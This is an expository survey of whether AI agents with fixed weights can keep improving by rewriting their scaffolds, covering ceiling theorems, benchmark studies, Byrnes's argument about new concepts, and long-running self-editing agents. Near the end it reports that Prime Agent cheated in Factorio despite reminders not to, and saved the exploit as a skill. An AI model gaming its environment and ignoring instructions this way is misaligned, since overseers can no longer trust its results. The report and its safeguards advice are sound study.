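### The argument for a ceiling

Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z, such as the share of tests that a program passes, and let z₀ be the first draft. In each round t, the agent revises the draft and raises its expected quality by at least ηₜ (eta), which is above zero. After T rounds, the expected quality is at least V(z₀) + η₁ + … + η_T. If quality cannot exceed some bound B, this sum cannot either, so for every T

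η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V(z₀)

If an endless series of positive gains has a finite total, the gains must shrink toward zero, though an individual gain may be larger than the one before it. The theorem is about revising a draft, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent's score as its scaffold changes.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then add two assumptions about an agent with fixed weights W. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, as when a saved script lets it test patches it could not test before. The second is that the agent's quality cannot exceed a limit, V*(W), with any scaffold the model can construct. Each rewrite may then raise the bound B, but never past V*(W). Raising V*(W) requires new weights or a new architecture.

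Suppose an agent scores 30%, its scaffold limits it to 70%, and each round closes half the remaining gap to that limit. After round 3, a rewrite of the scaffold raises the limit to 85%. The model itself limits the score to 90%.

| Round | Scaffold's limit | Score after the round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | – |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
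| 4 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| 5 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

After round 3, the trend pointed to a plateau at 70%. All the gains together can never exceed 60 points, but the rewrite raised the next gain from 2.5 points to 10 without changing the model. For this reason, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want safety audits to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but mostly schedule new assessments around training.

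The researchers checked the algebra in Lean, but a proof checker cannot establish that the assumptions hold for real agents. Nobody has measured V*(W).

### Why a percentage has to level off

A score with a maximum eventually levels off, even if the agent's model is retrained. If an agent starts at V₀ on a scale from 0 to 1 and gains c per round, it can keep that pace for at most (1 − V₀)/c rounds. For example, an agent that starts at 40% and gains two percentage points per round reaches 100% after 30 rounds.

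The paper also describes an opposite case, in which the reachable set grows enough to keep every gain above some fixed size, so quality grows without bound. This requires a measure with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, because the paper's own scale stops at 1. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of shrinking gains depends on a bounded score. With an unbounded score, they still expect progress to slow as the remaining errors get harder to fix and the agent overfits a fixed set of tests, but they have not proved that it must.

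An agent's score can rise by less each round even as its ability grows by more. Suppose an agent with ability a solves a share a/(1 + a) of the tasks. If its ability doubles each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its score rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%.

A fixed benchmark can also limit the search. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a search whose tasks got harder as its agents improved. The share of held-out mathematics problems that its agents solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1% by generation 15. Neither agent from a search with 76 fixed tasks solved as many. In the fixed search, later edits mostly protected or slightly improved results on problems the agents could already solve. Even with the harder tasks, most of the gain came early, and the share solved had reached 38.9% by generation 2.

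### How far away the ceiling might be

A model's score in any scaffold shows only the minimum it can reach, and early scores can be far below its ceiling. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecasting study that gives the same model 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the survey reports a range of only 73.2% to 77.6%. Those models may be closer to their ceiling, or the benchmark may have less room left for improvement.

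Repeated attempts raise the lower limit on what a fixed model can solve. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite problems in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analysed these runs and found that the share of problems left unsolved falls roughly as k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. At that rate, halving the share takes about 320 times as many attempts.

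These figures also show a problem with the definition of V*(W), which sets no limit on compute. A model that samples its words at random has a tiny chance of producing almost any short program. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even quite weak models could have a ceiling close to 100% on many tasks, so the ceiling is informative only for a fixed amount of compute.

### What a fixed model can compute in principle

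Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model with fixed weights and unlimited external memory can compute anything that any computer can. Without that memory, the context window limits what the model can compute.

The proof uses a universal Turing machine, a theoretical device that can run any program written on its tape. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step, the machine reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and enters its next state. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. A small program fetches the current prompt from memory, inserts the symbol on the tape, sends the text to the model and stores what the reply specifies, including which prompt comes next. The program can produce only 29 different texts, so Schuurmans sent all of them to Google's Flan-U-PaLM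 540B, with randomness switched off, and confirmed that every reply was correct. Because every possible step is correct, a run of any length is also correct.

That design needed outside software to interpret the model's replies. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed that need in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. In their version, the model reads along a string of text and adds its output to the end, so the string serves as the memory. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

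These results give little evidence of how well a coding agent can work. A laptop can also compute anything computable, given enough memory, but someone has to write the program. An agent with a shell can already run any program, but finding the right one is hard. Following a program is also different from understanding something new. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that such understanding requires changing the model's weights.

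The simulated machine would also be impractically slow. Each step takes a call to the model, so a billion steps at one call per second would take about 32 years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of error per step would leave only a 37% chance of completing a million steps correctly. Schuurmans found that some models failed and that even the successful one could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

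For an agent with enough memory, the ceiling V*(W) must come from what the model can find and carry out reliably with an acceptable amount of compute, because the proofs show that it is not a limit on what is computable.

### Levelling off in practice

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for shrinking gains in 1,650 runs of mini-SWE-agent on 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Each run had up to four rounds. Between rounds, the agent received nothing, its previous patch, or that patch and a list of the tests that still failed. The team tested each kind of feedback five times per problem with both Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

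The average gain in the best score so far fell from 9.7 points to 3.6 and then 3.3 for Haiku, and from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9 for Sonnet. The theorem predicts this pattern, but it would also appear without any ceiling in the model, because solved problems stay in the average and cannot gain more. In the condition that listed failing tests, the number of Sonnet runs with room to improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275, and the remaining ones were probably harder. The software also stopped each run at its first success, so the effect of further rounds on those runs is unknown. Most importantly, the scaffold's tools stayed the same, so the runs cannot show whether a growing scaffold would have sustained the gains.

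The choice of model mattered much more than the feedback. Haiku solved 44% to 49% of the problems and Sonnet solved 85% to 89%, where a problem counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. Both models were tested in the same scaffold, so these results don't show how much either could improve in a better one.

The team also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a series of saved changes, or commits, less than four hours apart. In 70% of sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added or deleted tended to fall from commit to commit. In a fitted model, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

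For comparison, the figure was 86% in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools. People can learn while they work, so the decline can occur without a fixed model. Programmers often make large changes first and then polish, so a small late commit may just mean the work is nearly finished. The measure also doesn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The net change in a session, as a share of all lines added or deleted, was about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet.

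### Other reasons a loop can stall

Experiments that do edit the scaffold suggest several causes for a plateau. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds for travel planning. An agent's score was the share of tasks on which it delivered a plan multiplied by the average quality of those plans. With Qwen3.5-4B, 13 rounds of editing raised the delivery rate from 59% to 88% and average quality from 0.27 to 0.33, so the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Delivering a plan every time at the same quality would add only 0.04 more. Three other small models, whose plans scored 0.13 to 0.17, made no measurable gain in five rounds.

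The fixed model seems to limit the gains here, because the edits mostly stopped agents from repeating themselves or running out of steps, and many plans were still poor. Tian and colleagues instead blame the information their loop gave the model that wrote the edits, which included detailed statistics on the scaffold's checks but no breakdown of why plans scored badly. A first attempt to supply the missing information, with a different planning model, brought no measurable gain, so weak planning ability remains a possible cause.

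A loop may also find good edits and fail to recognise them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analysed a cautious acceptance rule. It permits an average change of up to δ on tasks the agent already solves, but it counts all of that permitted change as a possible loss. The gain on failed tasks has to exceed this loss plus a margin of error ε. For tasks with only a pass or a fail, their result implies that the loop can accept nothing more once the agent's score reaches

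(1 − ε) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, progress stops at 86%, even if the model is capable of more. A rule that measures each edit's actual losses can go further, but in the worst case, the minimum number of runs needed to confirm a gain doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

In an experiment on data-science problems, Cai and colleagues used three methods to generate 288 candidate edits. The original validation accepted only two of them. In later tests, 26% to 39% of each method's edits appeared to meet the target for a useful edit, although these estimates have wide margins of error.

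The search procedure can also limit the gains. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that searches for faster low-level programs plateaued once their fixed way of choosing or changing candidates stopped producing useful ones. A system that could revise the procedure made further gains after such plateaus.

### What more copies can add

Running many copies of an agent is another way to get more from a fixed model. On a single task, however, choosing among the copies' drafts can't produce anything better than the best draft. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that the highest quality the group can reach equals the highest that any member can reach. If one copy's scaffold allows a quality of 0.7 and another's allows 0.8, the group can reach at most 0.8. Consulting every copy in each round can help the group reach that limit sooner.

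The theorem defines a ceiling as the best quality on any one task, so it does not limit how many tasks a mixed group can solve. For example, if agent A solves tasks 1 to 60 out of 100 and agent B solves tasks 41 to 100, each solves 60, but together they solve all 100 with a reliable checker to pick the correct draft. The ceiling is 1 for each agent and for the pair. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves without raising its total, so a group with different scaffolds could solve more tasks than any of its members alone.

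Without a checker, the copies might choose an answer by majority vote, which gets every task right only if fewer than half of them fail on each one. To test this condition, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treated five runs of each of the six combinations of model and feedback as 30 workers and counted how many failed each of the 55 problems. There was at least one problem that no worker solved, and there were 23 (42%) that at least half the workers failed. The average worker failed 36% of the problems.

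The voting result looks worse than the average partly because the group mixed 15 strong workers with 15 weak ones. A vote among only the Sonnet workers would fail on eight problems, and a vote among only the Haiku workers would fail on 30. Each result is about the same as that model's average worker. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes those mistakes hard to outvote. All the workers used models from one company, so the study does not show whether models from different companies would fail on different problems.

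Giving better workers more weight in the vote also has a limit. Suppose even the best weighted vote in a fixed group fails on a share ε₀ of the tasks. *Boosting*, a standard method, adds one worker's vote at a time and puts more weight on the tasks that the vote still gets wrong. For the method to keep working, each added worker must fail on at most a share ½ − γ of the reweighted tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that this can continue for at most ln(1/ε₀) / (2γ²) rounds. With ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 115 rounds, however much computing power is available.

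### An experiment that changes only the scaffold

To test whether scaffold changes extend what a fixed model can reach, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that they have not run. One model would work on the same tasks with four scaffolds:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- code search as well
- the ability to write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

The researchers would run every round, even after a success. For each scaffold, they would record the gain per round and the *coverage*, the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Coverage is a proxy for the set of solutions the agent can reach.

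If their hypothesis is right, gains shrink and coverage levels off while the tools stay the same. Adding a capability raises the level coverage reaches, and only an agent that builds its own tools can raise it during a run. Equal coverage with all four scaffolds would count against the hypothesis, as would gains that decline in the same way with every scaffold, as they do in ordinary editing.

Keeping the scaffolds separate would take care, because an agent that can run tests through a shell can usually also search code and save scripts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit they have no sharp test for when an action enlarges the reachable set. The experiment also could not determine V*(W), since an untried scaffold might do better.

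*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes fairly close to this design, comparing three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, and the model explained 2.7%. For pass-or-fail results, those shares correspond to typical differences of at most about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. But all three scaffolds let the agent run shell commands, so it could already run tests, search code and write scripts.

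Scores can differ much more between less similar scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. Different teams built these scaffolds, with different budgets, so the gap does not show which parts mattered. Single scores also do not show whether the better scaffold let the model reach new solutions or only made it more likely to find solutions it could already reach, so the proposed experiment measures coverage over many attempts.

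## The argument that new understanding requires changed weights

Better tools and more attempts help only if the model can recognise and use the right idea, and some tasks may need an idea that did not come up in its training. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a scaffold cannot make up for a missing idea of this kind. On his view, a language model gets its understanding from training, which changes the weights, and no amount of text in the context window can replace that training. If he is right, self-editing agents could become much better at applying what their models already understand but could not build up a new field of knowledge.

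### Keeping information and building knowledge

Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. A file can do the first, for example by recording which database a project uses. Working in a profession for twenty years changes how a person thinks about almost every problem in it, and Byrnes argues that no set of notes could do the same for a 15-year-old. His examples of real learning include AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It started with random weights, which an update rule adjusted as it played. Each new skill could build on earlier ones, and the program found strategies that nobody had shown it.

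A fixed model might still imitate such a process inside its context window. To test this idea, Byrnes imagines training a network to predict the moves of a second program while that program learns a video game from scratch, then freezing the network's weights. The frozen network can probably copy moves it has seen, but to keep improving as the second program would, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice and thinks the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out. He accepts that reading examples in the context window can have the same effect as a few weight updates.

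Some papers report that networks learned how to improve at a task from recordings of other programs being trained. Byrnes objects that these papers do not separate learning how to learn from learning the strategies those programs found. Similarly, someone who watches a friend struggle for an hour to beat an opponent in a video game may then win in five minutes, but only because the friend has already found the opponent's weak point.

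He suggests testing this by cutting the recordings off well before the teacher reaches its best play, then seeing whether the imitator goes on to beat everything in its training data. One critic cited a published graph as an example of such improvement, but agreed after a closer look that it was not one.

### The linear algebra thought experiment

Suppose developers train a large model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it tricky questions that the books do not answer, or ask it to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote.

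Linear algebra deals with grids of numbers, called matrices, and their effect on lists of numbers, called vectors. Its ideas depend heavily on one another. An *eigenvector* of a matrix M, for example, is a nonzero vector v that satisfies

Mv = λv

for some number λ (lambda), so multiplying v by M only rescales it. To follow this definition, a reader has to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector. A typical sentence in a textbook connects several such terms and means little to a reader who knows none of them.

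A person can study the books for weeks and become familiar with one idea before moving on to the next. A fixed model processes the hundredth page with the same weights as the first. It produces each word in a *forward pass*, which sends the text through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the current word and earlier ones, but never what higher layers computed. For example, when layer 4 processes word 72, it cannot use anything layer 7 computed at word 12.

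A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces a word. If a model had 80 layers and needed ten of them to work out each unfamiliar idea, one pass could handle a chain of at most eight ideas. Real networks do not divide their work so neatly, but the number of layers still limits them. Byrnes concludes that for every word it writes, the model reads the textbooks and its own notes "with fresh eyes" and has only one pass to make sense of them.

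### Replies and Byrnes's answers

Critics reply that writing removes the limit. The model uses its top layer's output to choose each word, then feeds that word into the bottom layer on the next pass. With L layers and T written words, a chain of reasoning can have up to about L × T steps instead of L. The model could work out what a matrix does, write down an explanation and rely on it later. The network also keeps each layer's results for earlier words while they are in the context window, and critics argue that these stored results can serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

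Byrnes answers that the model's explanation is just more text, like another textbook page, and the model must still understand it within the same number of layers on the next pass. The textbooks already contain careful explanations, so if a good explanation were enough, the model would not need to write its own. The stored results help less than they seem to, because those from lower layers reflect little processing and the richer ones are available only to higher layers.

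The dispute is then about whether any text could make a new idea usable within one pass. Byrnes thinks no text could do this for something like eigenvectors. His critics think near-future models might manage it. Developers could train a model on long tasks until it learned to write notes that suit its own lower layers, such as analogies with concepts from its training. The model could also write several explanations of the same idea and use another when one failed. In the example above, a note that cut the number of layers needed for each idea from ten to two would let one pass handle a chain of 40 ideas instead of eight. Such training does change the weights, but it could happen once, before developers freeze them, and it would teach the model how to take notes rather than teach it linear algebra.

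The depth limit alone does not establish Byrnes's conclusion, because a model can write the next useful word without processing the whole subject in one pass. A long calculation can proceed in small steps that each use only two or three ideas. Choosing which step to take is harder and may require the connected understanding that Byrnes has in mind.

Another reply is that much useful work needs few new concepts. AI research, for instance, already has well-developed ideas from statistics, machine learning and performance engineering, and combining them may still lead to many discoveries. Byrnes says something similar about programming. One public training set contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read without sleeping. He believes someone who had read that much could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

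The argument therefore implies that coding agents will struggle mainly in unusual private codebases, where many parts depend on each other in ways that appear nowhere on the internet. Byrnes thinks models do fail more often there.

### Which parts are open to testing

Standard language models have a fixed-depth forward pass, but the claims about what they can learn within that depth are predictions, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch on data with much of modern science and engineering removed. A smaller version could remove a single concept, such as angular momentum, while keeping ordinary momentum and rotation. If the model could learn the missing concept from a textbook and use it to solve new problems, researchers could try longer chains of missing concepts to find where it begins to fail.

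Byrnes also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that some people doing highly original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Both fit his theory, but they also fit a weaker one, in which models can learn new concepts from text, but only slowly and unreliably. Companies would still pay for training data in that case, since training a model on a subject once is cheaper than having it reread the textbooks for every task.

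### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In the spring of 2026, Byrnes observed that mathematicians seemed to agree language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models of that period were starting to prove minor theorems that working mathematicians could use.

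Much bigger results soon followed. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) recounts that in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. The article, published in August, still judged AI models far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, about the equations for fluid flow.

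It is harder to establish whether the autumn results needed new concepts. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the same problem and on the related Euler equations. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at a press briefing that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar one. The magazine also reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI before its model finished its work. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the result.

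Whichever account is right, the Navier–Stokes solution is weak evidence that a model can invent concepts, because its method resembled one others had already found. The Euler proof is better evidence because it used a different method, but that method could still be a new combination of known ideas. Neither man's account settles whether the proofs introduced a concept new to mathematicians.

The results show that models can prove more than minor theorems, even if they lack new concepts. Byrnes had not claimed otherwise, and he explicitly left open whether language models could reach superintelligence. According to Bubeck, the Navier–Stokes proof took a weekend. That is very little time to retrain a large model, so most of the progress probably came from search and written reasoning with existing weights.

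A better test of Byrnes's narrower claim would be whether mathematicians adopt definitions from the models' proofs and build further theory on them. Adoption may take years, and it depends on what companies publish. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* that a company could run an automated search with enormous computing power and keep the process private, solving the problem but adding almost nothing to mathematics.

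### Notes and long context as a substitute

A competing view, known as *prosaic continual learning*, is that agents can learn on the job without weight updates. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window, along with detailed documentation it can look up later. Supporters accept that this does not yet work very well. To write a good memory, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will respond to the memory.

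Developers could train this skill directly. They would have a model finish a task and write notes, then give the notes to fresh copies of the model and score those copies on similar and unrelated tasks. The model would learn from the unrelated tasks when to ignore a note, and a length penalty would keep the notes short.

A rough calculation shows how long the context window could last. Suppose it holds one million tokens and the agent keeps half of it free for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in

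500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

If an agent adds only 1,000 tokens of notes a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. By then, a newer model will probably be available that can use the notes and shorten them.

The prosaic view is closer to Byrnes's than it first appears. Its supporters expect notes to supply information about a particular job, and gains in intelligence to come only from the next model, which has new weights. The two sides differ mainly on how often a job requires new understanding before that model arrives. An agent that maintains a company's website may never need new understanding, but a group of agents cut off from the world for a century and expected to found new sciences certainly would.

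Researchers long concentrated on the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that large, extensively trained models suffer much less from this but are still poor at *cumulative learning*, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts, for example, picks up the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. A language model can often learn a new task within its context window, but there is no general way to retain what it learned beyond that context.

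Lampinen lists notes as one of several partial solutions, along with looking up old documents and training the contents of the context window into the weights. Each has limits. For example, a model can fit only so many notes into its window. He thinks combining these methods might be enough, but also that AI systems may need kinds of learning that work together over every timescale, as in brains. Unlike Byrnes, he does not rule out that notes and retrieval can contribute to real continual learning. He also points out that a model may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal. For example, it can produce new mathematical insights even if a person would learn the subject more efficiently.

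### Ouroboros: memory over months

A long-running agent gives some idea of how notes and code edits work in practice. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that an agent can rewrite, with other models reviewing each change. One copy, named Hope, ran for 161 days and exchanged messages with about 3,600 people. By August 2026, its code had received 1,085 self-modification commits, about 94% of them written by the agent, and it had used $110,600 worth of model calls.

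Some of these edits fixed faults that came up in ordinary use. When people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the cause and added a check for duplicates. Its reviews of its own code also kept failing because they included more text than the reviewing model could read, so Hope wrote a new procedure that selects the most connected files first.

The study shows that an agent can keep repairing itself for months, but not that it came to understand more, because the study doesn't report repeated tests of Hope's ability. Its benchmark scores, such as 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, come from separate copies with self-editing switched off, so they measure a finished scaffold and do not show what further edits would add.

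One of the benchmarks, CL-Bench, does test memory by giving an agent a series of related tasks in each of six domains. Ouroboros, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, cleared the conversation between questions but kept its stored notes. It scored 0.2301, compared with 0.1960 for the same model with the whole history in its prompt and 0.1855 for Claude Code. Selected notes can therefore be more useful than a complete record, although differences between the scaffolds may explain part of the lead.

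Some notes also became outdated when the structure of the data changed. Sometimes the agent retrieved notes from the wrong domain, or wrote down a useful lesson only after the task where it would have helped. These are problems with storing and finding information, and proponents of the prosaic view expect better models to reduce them.

### Procedures that the model need not understand each time

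Code offers a way around part of Byrnes's argument. Suppose the model without linear algebra reads a textbook's method for solving systems of equations, translates it line by line into a program, and checks the program against the book's worked examples. From then on, the model can supply the equations and read the answer without working through the method or understanding why it works.

The program also avoids the limit on depth. Solving 100 equations with 100 unknowns by the standard method takes about 670,000 arithmetic operations, and a laptop can do them all in the time between two of the model's words. With only a written note about the method, the model would still have to carry out those steps itself.

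The model still has to write a correct program, recognise when a problem calls for it and detect when the answer is wrong. An engineer who understands eigenvectors can recognise that a question about a vibrating bridge is an eigenvector problem, even if the question doesn't mention them. A stored program does not give the model that ability. Byrnes already accepts that a model can carry out a computation without understanding it, as in the proofs of computational universality, so an agent that uses such programs well does not refute him, though it does show that some tasks require less understanding than they seem to.

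*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured example from Pokémon games. The agent starts with little more than a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area and the game's buttons. At regular intervals, the same model reads the recent record of play and edits the agent's instructions, memory, sub-agents and skills. The game never restarts, so each edit has to help with the play that follows.

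Some of the skills were programs for finding a route around obstacles. At first, the best of these programs produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. The model's weights did not change, and it did not have to work out a repair again each time it used a repaired program.

The overall benefit depended on the model. These are the median results for Pokémon Emerald, where completion is the share of 31 milestones that the agent reached:

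| Model | Minimal scaffold | Continual Harness, starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% at similar or higher cost, across all variants |

The strong model could already complete nearly all the milestones, so self-editing mainly made it cheaper to run. The weak model did worse when it could edit its scaffold. Saved procedures can reduce how often a model has to solve a problem, but it has to solve the problem correctly at least once.

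### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Pokémon is a poor test of new understanding because the internet is full of guides to it. A better test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers avoided the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

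Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness: An Efficient Self-Improving Agent on ARC-AGI-3*, ran their system on the 25 public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared it with Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills:

| Measure | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
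| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Continual Harness completed fewer levels but scored higher because it needed far fewer actions. Saved skills accounted for 62% of its actions. In a typical successful game, it explored during the first few levels, wrote programs based on the rules it had found, and used those programs to clear later levels quickly. Hermes wrote similar programs, such as ones to read the game board or search for a solution, but threw most of them away. Only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or a memory.

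The stopping rules exaggerate the difference in actions and cost. Continual Harness had to stop once a level took more than five times as many actions as a person needed, so its average could never exceed five times the human count. Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Each system also played each game only once.

Scores rose much further with a stronger model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines Continual Harness with a Python session that stays open for the whole task, where the agent can keep data, search its own history and start sub-agents from code. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 95.5% on the public games, compared with a published score of 30% for the model in a simpler setup. According to Agentpedia, 95.5% was the best run, the median run scored 95.24%, and the reference score for human experts is 95.4%.

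This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules and use them well, but much weaker evidence about self-editing. Karten and colleagues state that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold, partly because the 30% comes from other people's tests. Simpler scaffolds have also done at least as well. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with a plain loop and basic tools, which let the model search a log of the game and write scripts. NVIDIA reports 100% with the same model in its own scaffold, AVO. The Strands and Prime Agent scaffolds both keep a lasting record of the game and let the model run code.

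The games also don't settle the dispute over new concepts. A person can probably learn one of the games in a single sitting, while Byrnes is concerned with knowledge that takes people weeks or years to build. A game's rules may be new to the model, but it can probably describe them with ideas it already has, such as moving, matching and blocking. The textbooks in the thought experiment require many new ideas that depend on one another. Because the games are public, a recent model may also have seen some of them in training.

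Reusable code does not always lead to better results either. In another of Karten and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. In the Prime Agent scaffold, the model Kimi K3 wrote a function that ran about 90 preliminary experiments and all 19 of its record-setting runs. In the scaffold made by Kimi K3's own developer, it edited files directly and built nothing similar. But across the three models tested, the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records compared with the variation between runs.

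### When a saved procedure is wrong

An agent that runs a procedure without rethinking it can also repeat a mistake. In one of the live Pokémon runs that preceded Continual Harness, a Gemini model kept overshooting its target in a menu. It deleted an existing tool, wrote a new one and added a note to itself to trust the new tool's output. But it called the tool in the wrong format, so the tool did not work as intended. The agent remained stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

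Prime Agent saved a more serious error while playing Factorio, a game about building factories. It discovered commands that could place resources directly into its machines, used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, and saved the trick as a skill. Karten and colleagues recommend giving such agents only the permissions they need, checking the state of the game independently and making bad edits reversible. In both cases the model could write a working procedure or a clear note, but it did not recognise that it should not rely on what it had saved.

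## What weight updates add

Training changes how a model responds to everything it reads, including its own saved notes, so it might teach the model when to distrust them. If Byrnes is right that new understanding has to form in the weights, an agent needs training to acquire it. In 2026, several groups either combined weight updates with scaffold edits or compared the two.

### Cost, speed and control

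An agent can add a rule to its instructions to run the tests before submitting a patch, or its developers can train the model to run them without being told. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce good examples. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well.

In both routes, much of the budget goes to running the agent, either to test scaffold edits or to record its work for training. In *DCAS* (2026), which trains agents on successful runs, collecting those runs is the largest cost. The training itself also needs hardware. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues used six Nvidia H100 processors for about 19 hours to train a 27-billion-parameter model once.

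Once an agent is in use, training a lesson into its weights can make it cheaper to run, because the prompt no longer needs instructions for that lesson. If an agent calls its model 50 times per task, 1,000 tokens of standing instructions add 50,000 tokens to each task.

Anyone who controls the agent's files can edit its scaffold, and the edit can take effect in the next session. Training takes longer and requires access to the weights, which the makers of the strongest models do not release. The experiments below mostly train openly available models.

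Scaffold edits are also easier to undo one at a time. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that uses images of cells to predict how drugs work. Its loop added a rule for stopping early, which broke cases the agent had previously solved, then switched off that rule in the next round while keeping another edit. Developers can undo training by restoring older weights or removing an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, but either step usually removes useful lessons along with the bad one.

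A reviewer can read a changed line of code, although its effect may not be obvious, as with AIDE²'s idle rule. Changed weights are much harder to read, so the reviewer mostly has to test the model to find out what it does differently.

### Forgetting in weights and in text

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Let L_A and L_B be the model's errors on an old task A and a new task B. A small training step of size η (eta) on task B changes the error on task A by about

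−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. If the two gradients broadly agree, learning B also improves A. If they conflict, their product is negative and the error on A rises. Training only on examples of B does not reveal the damage.

Scaffolds have a similar problem, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's rule that ended phone tasks too early. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that compressing an agent's context can erase the rare evidence that its environment has changed. The model keeps its abilities in such cases, so restoring the old text or code can recover the agent's performance.

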